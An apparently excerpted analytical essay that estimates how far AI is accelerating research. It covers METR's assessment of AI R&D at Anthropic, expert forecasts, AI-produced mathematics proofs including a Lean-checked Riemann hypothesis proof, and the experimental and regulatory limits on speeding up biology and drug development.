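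Other adjustments lower the estimate. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first randomised trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since.

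Some of the new code may have hardly any value. Kwa has seen people at METR redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress, but they may also write code with AI because it is fun. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive in the rest of their work, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. After considering these factors, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5.

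AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because AI research also needs chips. Under Redwood Research's formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast, and AI as a whole about 1.4 times as fast. By this estimate, an eightfold rise in code speeds up progress by about 40%. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

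### Days that contain more than a day's work

Epoch AI measured output in hours of work instead of lines of code, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anyone can check this code, unlike Anthropic's records. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and the pull requests, or packages of code changes, that they submitted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread those hours over the days the engineer had worked on the pull request, and added up each engineer's hours for each day.

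| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours of work | Days with at least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On some days, an engineer produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted. The share of such days rose from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% was only two days out of 101. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, the share rose more than tenfold. On three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter, however, the engineers produced work that would have taken less than 12 hours unassisted.

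The estimated hours are an upper bound on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three models' estimates for a typical package was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models ranked the packages in almost the same order. If the true times were half the estimates, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of work, which a determined person could do. An engineer who spent a week on a change but recorded it on Friday would appear to have done a week's work that day. Such errors distort the estimated hours per day more than their trend over time, unless AI has also changed how engineers record their work.

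### Why speed and value diverge

Counts of code and hours don't measure the value of the work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported completing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

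The range comes from three versions of the value question. One asked how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked about the fraction of the value. METR had expected the first and third to give about the same answer, but they did not, which suggests that people find it hard to put a number on value.

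Speed can rise more than value because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks much faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 hours on her main work, which AI makes 1.5 times as fast, so she does what would have taken 45 hours by hand. She spends the other 10 hours building charts and small tools, which AI makes 7.5 times as fast, so she does what would have taken 75 hours. The whole week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is 3 times as fast. But an hour of making charts and tools by hand is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of main work, so the 75 hours are worth 15. The week's output is therefore worth 45 + 15 = 60 hours of main work done by hand, which is only 1.5 times the 40 she could do before.

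This researcher's time is still well spent, since an hour with AI yields 1.5 units of value on either kind of work. Anthropic's staff do this kind of extra work too. In the company's August 2025 survey of 132 of them, 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, according to @IT's *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*. Speed can also understate AI's value when AI lets people do something important that they couldn't do before.

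The median respondent to METR's survey put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own speed. Or they may have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less. METR leans towards the first explanation.

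Seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this person had gained more in quantity than in value. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

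### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than METR's respondents. In August 2025 they estimated that AI had made them 50% more productive. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, which the company considered somewhat too high. The Indian Express reported that by October 2026, people using Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

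These polls are poor evidence of how fast research is moving. METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's earlier surveys for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the October answers came from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack and that METR gave them very little weight. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains are not equivalent to gains for the whole company.

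For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. They judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

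The main public evidence is METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

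The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

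METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Redwood's formula, that would require staff to be about 4 times as productive, not 12. Some of the October gains may not have reached finished models yet, but under the formula, a twelvefold gain for each person would still produce much less than twelvefold progress.

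Anthropic also classifies its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. In August 2026 AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not handle any of the measured areas entirely by itself. By Amdahl's law, if the tasks AI leads used to take 26% of the time and AI now did them instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A person still supervises these tasks, so the gain from them alone would be smaller, but AI also helps with most of the other work.

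Anthropic has reason to prefer a high estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, because rapid progress attracts investors, and METR published its assessment in the month when the company planned to go public. It also has reason to prefer a low estimate, because a doubling of the pace is a threshold in its own safety policy. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought it more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed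 a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

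### What researchers expected from a 900-fold workforce

No company has records from a workforce hundreds of times larger than its present one, so the only evidence about such a workforce is opinion. In March 2024 Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each colleague. Each copy would have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, so research labour would rise 900-fold. The supply of chips would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra computing to run the copies. Each researcher estimated how much faster one past project would have gone, and how long the field would take to make several years of ordinary progress.

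| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Progress of the field | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2, 10 in 4 to 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 or more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in about 4 months, 10 in 3 to 4 years | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1, 10 in 1 to 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

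Even the most optimistic researcher expected 900 times the labour to produce 20 times the progress. The most cautious expected 1.5 times, which is below the range of 2 to 20 that Forethought gives in its summary. Applying Redwood's formula to the 30-fold thinking speed alone gives 4.7, near the middle of the guesses. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up is possible only if the work that extra labour cannot shorten takes up no more than 5% of the time today.

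Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more ideas would only make the queue longer. Another could list many things worth improving, from model design to the choice of training data, but testing each change would still take computing power. More staff could also slow each other down, for instance by having to review each other's code.

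The researchers disagreed about how far clever work could get around this limit. One expected experiments without bugs to be only 5% faster, while others thought they might be up to five times as fast. The answer depended partly on what counted as a bug. Coding errors rarely ruin a large experiment, because researchers test the code on a small scale first. But avoiding bugs would save much more time if the term also covers running the wrong experiment because the question was confused. Estimates of the gain from using people and chips better ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

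Cheap labour would help small experiments most, because it would remove the limit that coding time often places on them. However, their results do not always hold for larger models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Economists who have tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power disagree about whether results from small experiments hold for larger models.

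Forethought found the five through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. They had never seen an AI system do much of their work. The imaginary copies were only as skilled as existing staff, so the scenario leaves out gains in quality like the one on TasteVal's tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of each hour of computing than the experts did. At Anthropic, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during its assessment, and Anthropic's research labour has not grown anywhere near 900-fold.

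### Forecasts of the pace of research

The interviews covered what would follow if AI could already do all the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes an August 2025 pilot study in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold before 2029. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up would mean millionfold growth in two years.

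The median estimates were 20% for the specialists and 8% for the superforecasters, but participants disagreed widely. On several questions, their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate, and that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

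Participants said that seeing AI succeed at day-long research tasks would hardly change their estimates, because many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still doubt it. The participants therefore disagree about both when capable AI will arrive and whether it would bring fast progress.

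Some later forecasts were too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped devise the slow-corporations thought experiment, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. METR's estimate of about 2 is well above Greenblatt's range, although its lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of that range. METR's estimate can't be compared directly with the threefold speed-up in the pilot study, because METR compared one company's benchmark scores with those of 2024 and 2025, while the pilot study's forecasters compared the whole field's effective compute with that of 2018 to 2024.

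thezvi also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from under 1% to 26% took six months, so the trend is short. Like Jack Clark's forecast, the extrapolation concerns what AI will be able to do, not how fast the field will move.

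## Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check a formal proof, whereas outsiders have to trust most of what AI companies report about their own research. Mathematics also avoids the slow experiments that hold back biology and AI research. If AI can make any field advance ten or a hundred times as fast, mathematics should be among the first.

### The count of solved problems

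*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest count so far, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. The most solved in any earlier year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was less than 32.

Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, or 16 times the record. The average from 1992 to 2025 was at most 0.91 a year (31 problems in 34 years), so the new rate is at least 70 times the average. The timing points to AI as the cause. Alberto (2026) recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem. In May an OpenAI model became the first AI to solve a prominent open problem on its own.

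Part of the rise could come from a backlog of famous problems. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems on the list would last about 13 months, so this pace cannot continue for long unless the list grows. Even if AI solved none of them for the next two and a half years, the three-year average would be 10.7 a year, still 2.7 times the old record and about 12 times the old average.

How long the pace lasts also depends on the supply of new problems. Willems tracks an online database of problems linked to the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Since the first snapshot, the number of resolved problems has grown by 224, raising their share from 35.5% to 47.2%. But the database grew by 229 problems in the same period, so the number unresolved rose from 640 to 645. However, adding an old question to a database is easier than thinking of a good new one. Defector points out that mathematicians form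 new conjectures while struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some mathematicians have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, to keep the conjectures from AI companies' bots.

Greater effort could also explain part of the rise. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and cost an estimated $10 million or more. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as about 440 people work in a year.

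The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October were much cheaper. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, the total per result was $1,100 to $11,000. That would buy 9 to 90 hours of a specialist's time at $119 an hour, the rate the TasteVal study used for its experts. A bigger budget therefore cannot explain the October results, although the estimate leaves out the cost of training the model.

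AI companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. By OpenAI's account, only 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved, and another 27% are solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it received. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve.

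The successes include 90 of the 500 most important open problems according to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which asks language models to compare problems in pairs. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model got results on 18% of them, compared with 8% of the rest. The companies also had no influence on djbinder's ranking, which depends on what mathematicians wrote. But a problem that many papers mention has a large literature, which may favour a system that can draw on all of it.

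Two other tests choose their problems in advance. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten answers were probably right. These questions were easier than open problems in one respect, because people had already solved them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of problems that nobody had solved, which mathematicians helped sort by significance. A public list like this shows the failures as well as the successes.

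### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic could not have picked the Riemann hypothesis for being easy. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi points out that it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of powerful AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected one in 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 about a month earlier.

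The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals zero. These zeros determine how much the number of primes below x can differ from a simple formula. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. If he was right, the error in the formula is at most roughly x^(1/2).

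In August, a partial result from Claude raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10¹⁶, that limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

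Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The method relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the missing technique. Claude worked out that the chain needed √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for the first million numbers. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions and admits to not yet being an expert in the parts it worked out.

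The final effort took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked without AI on a different proof for almost 12 years and has not finished it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His effort has lasted about a hundred times as long, but that ratio is not a reliable estimate of the speed-up because it leaves out Alpöge's preparation. After graduating in 2014, Alpöge said his dream was to solve this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

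Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers Masullo's unfinished proof credible. If it can be completed, people might have proved the hypothesis within a few years without AI, in which case AI brought the result forward by less than the forecast of 2035 suggests.

### How a computer checked the proof

Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a readable paper. Lean checks every step of a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one mathematicians care about. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate programs accepted the proof.

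Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log of similar checks by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

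Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate it into Lean, which used to take specialists years. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, a team of Claude agents completed a translation in 11 days. The original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

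A counterexample can be even quicker to check, because this often takes only a calculation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that on a Sunday in July, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and others had verified it by the next morning.

### Matrix multiplication and the problems still open

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, including when they train and run AI. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or a billion when n is 1,000. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and decades of further work brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 2.25. In November, according to Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*, the company announced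 a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent cuts the work for matrices 10,000 wide from about 3 billion steps to 1 billion. Those factors matter a great deal in practice, and thezvi (2026) mentions in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster. The result would count as a major success in a tally of solved problems, but it has not changed the cost of computing. The November proof also means that no amount of research capacity will lower the exponent further.

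AI has so far failed on many problems. OpenAI's model produced no publishable result on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thinks an answer could be near, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*.

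The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows one way AI still falls short. The elliptic curve y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Every other solution in fractions can be built from that one, so the curve has rank 1. Mathematicians look for curves with as many independent solutions as possible. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine describes in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

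Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes this search among the problems whose answers a program can check. But mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks can grow without limit. Answering that requires a general argument, which no number of record-breaking curves can supply, however fast the search.

### What the results owe to speed, attempts and quality

AI is certainly faster at some of the work. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, used an AI model to do in a day routine work that would previously have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If "weeks" means three working weeks, that is 15 times faster.

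Speed alone cannot explain the October results, however. Leech and colleagues guess that the model used 1 to 20 million tokens per result. A person thinking in words at the speed of speech would need two weeks to ten months of working time to produce that much text. Experts had tried and failed for decades to solve many of the problems, so people had surely spent longer than that on them. The model must have used its thinking time better, or drawn on knowledge that the experts lacked.

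The number of attempts matters more. OpenAI tried its model on thousands of problems, mostly with one prompt each. Few mathematicians would choose a project with a 9% chance of success, but at a few hundred dollars a try the failures hardly matter, provided someone can tell them from the successes. Lean makes telling them apart much easier. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had one.

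The best evidence for the quality of AI's thinking comes from mathematicians who recognised their own ideas in its solutions. Roman Sauer describes one such case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He found his favourite trick, replacing one geometric object with another from a different field, in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems. Studies of human specialisation suggest that people rarely know enough fields to make such connections.

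Sceptics reply that a system that has read everything would be expected to combine known methods. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports the view that AI cannot yet make truly new leaps. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function gives them some support, because the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Yet Sauer also quotes the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If so, combining tricks better than people do would be enough to transform the field.

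The figures don't support another objection, that AI mainly searches for counterexamples, which need less insight than general proofs. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone understand why. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says the Riemann proof "doesn't answer" that question at all, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without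 producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, have argued similarly since 1979 that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised, generalised and used it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they add that this process depends on scarce human attention, and that a flood of unread proofs makes the important ones harder to find.

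If a specialist needs a month to study one of OpenAI's 722 papers, reading the whole release would take one person 60 years. Mathematicians could manage that once. But if AI companies published as much every month, 722 specialists would have to read full time, and only a few people are qualified to judge any particular paper. Even certification is falling behind. Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed one of at least 12 announced proofs.

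Some of the lost understanding has practical value. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. It came from people who understood several fields well enough to ask whether most of the scans were necessary. According to Alberto's summary in *Millennium Pastimes* (2026), Tao is concerned that being given the answer to a problem does not change a mathematician as struggling with it does.

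People can still learn from what AI finds. A week after OpenAI's result in May, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. Others cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000. Contributors to Tao's blog have started a project to turn the proof into text that a person can follow.

AI systems may not have to wait for mathematicians to study a new result before building on it. OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for each equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which the model could use before any mathematician had studied them.

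## Laboratory science and medicine, where experiments set the pace

A biologist with a new idea has to grow cells, breed mice or recruit patients to find out whether it is right, whereas a computer can check a long proof in under half an hour. This makes biology a harder test than mathematics of whether more thinking brings faster progress. Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold.

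### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do almost everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes. These tools speed up the work of everyone who uses them. He thinks they could be found at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

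Part of Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He says many of the successful projects were cheap or began as afterthoughts, which makes it less likely that these people succeeded because their laboratories had more money. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. He also thinks most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many at once.

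The delays are mixed evidence that better thinking would speed up research. It would have helped with CRISPR if the 25-year delay happened because nobody thought of a use for it, although some of that time may have gone to experiments that had to come first. But Amodei also mentions promising work, such as mRNA vaccines, that stalled for years because other scientists would not support it. Somebody already had the idea in those cases, and more ideas would not have brought in funding.

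The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, but the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole advances 5.5 times as fast. Amodei expects the other half to speed up too, because he believes it mostly follows from the major discoveries.

He doubts that a century of biology could fit into one year, mainly because advances can require repeated experiments. If each round of animal experiments takes three months, only four rounds fit in a year, and an advance that needs ten rounds takes two and a half years however clever the researchers are.

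### Where the time goes

Amodei acknowledges that growing cells or running a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years, or decades if the outcome is slow to appear. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists further delays. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some experiments give no useful result until the mice are old. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Ethics committees must approve work on people and animals, and universities' lawyers must agree on who may use which data. In Blekhman's example, reading and forming hypotheses take only 5% of a project.

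Some of these waits overlap, since a researcher can apply for the next grant while the mice age. Others come from institutions, which can change. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. This reduction of almost a year and a half did not require AI.

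### A ten-year drug programme

According to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), developing a drug takes ten years. Clinical trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 measures its benefits and risks in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured clinical development time for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median was 6.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development, and 7.2 years for the others.

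If trials take six of the ten years and AI makes everything before them instantaneous, the drug is ready in six years, a 1.7-fold speed-up. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports that nine companies took a median of 13.5 years from their first funding to approval, with 7.9 of those years coming after the start of phase 1. Eliminating the time before phase 1 would therefore give the same 1.7-fold speed-up.

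Even a speed-up of 1.7 is optimistic, because the four years before trials include work on cells and animals. If that work takes two of the four years and AI cannot shorten it, the speed-up is only 1.25. Trials can also take longer than six years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an estimate that successful drugs spend 9.2 years in trials and 1.3 years in regulatory review, or 10.5 years in total.

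Shorter trials would help more. The table compares several trial lengths with the ten-year programme, assuming that everything before the trials becomes instantaneous.

| Drugs | Years in trials | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Median without an expedited programme | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Median with at least one expedited programme | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Median with accelerated approval | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Median for cancer drugs matched to selected patients | 4.9 | 2.0 |
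| Adagrasib, a cancer drug | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Amodei's estimate for a highly effective drug, from start to finish | 1 | 10 |

Accelerated approval saves time by letting companies measure an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Companies often still have to confirm the benefit later, so part of the wait comes after approval.

Matching a drug to the patients most likely to respond may shorten trials. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found a median of 58.8 months in trials for cancer drugs developed this way, compared with 93.5 months for the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but there is a statistical reason to expect shorter trials. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. Suppose a trial needs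 1,200 patients, recruits 50 a month and follows each of them for a year. Recruitment takes 24 months, so the trial takes 36. If the drug worked twice as well, 300 patients would be enough, recruitment would take 6 months, and the trial would take 18.

Amodei's answer to slow trials relies on this effect. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which worked very well, in nine months. But the pandemic also made those vaccines urgent, and a drug against ageing could not show its full effect in a year, however well it worked.

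Better drug candidates would increase the number of new drugs even if every trial took as long as before. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve about 12% of the drugs that enter trials, a rate that has hardly changed in decades. If AI doubled the rate to 24%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs a year, and if every candidate succeeded, they would yield about eight times as many.

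Good choices matter most when researchers must learn from one failed trial before they can plan the next. If curing a disease takes three ten-year programmes in a row, instant thinking would cut the total from 30 years to 18. Also finding the right drug at the first attempt would cut it to 6 years, five times faster than the original 30.

Some companies are trying to predict failures before a trial starts. A Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and estimates how they would respond to the drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters forecasts for several major trials, and five of the first six results matched. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but short. The one miss was a Novartis heart drug that the company had predicted would work but did not.

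### Hypotheses from Co-Scientist

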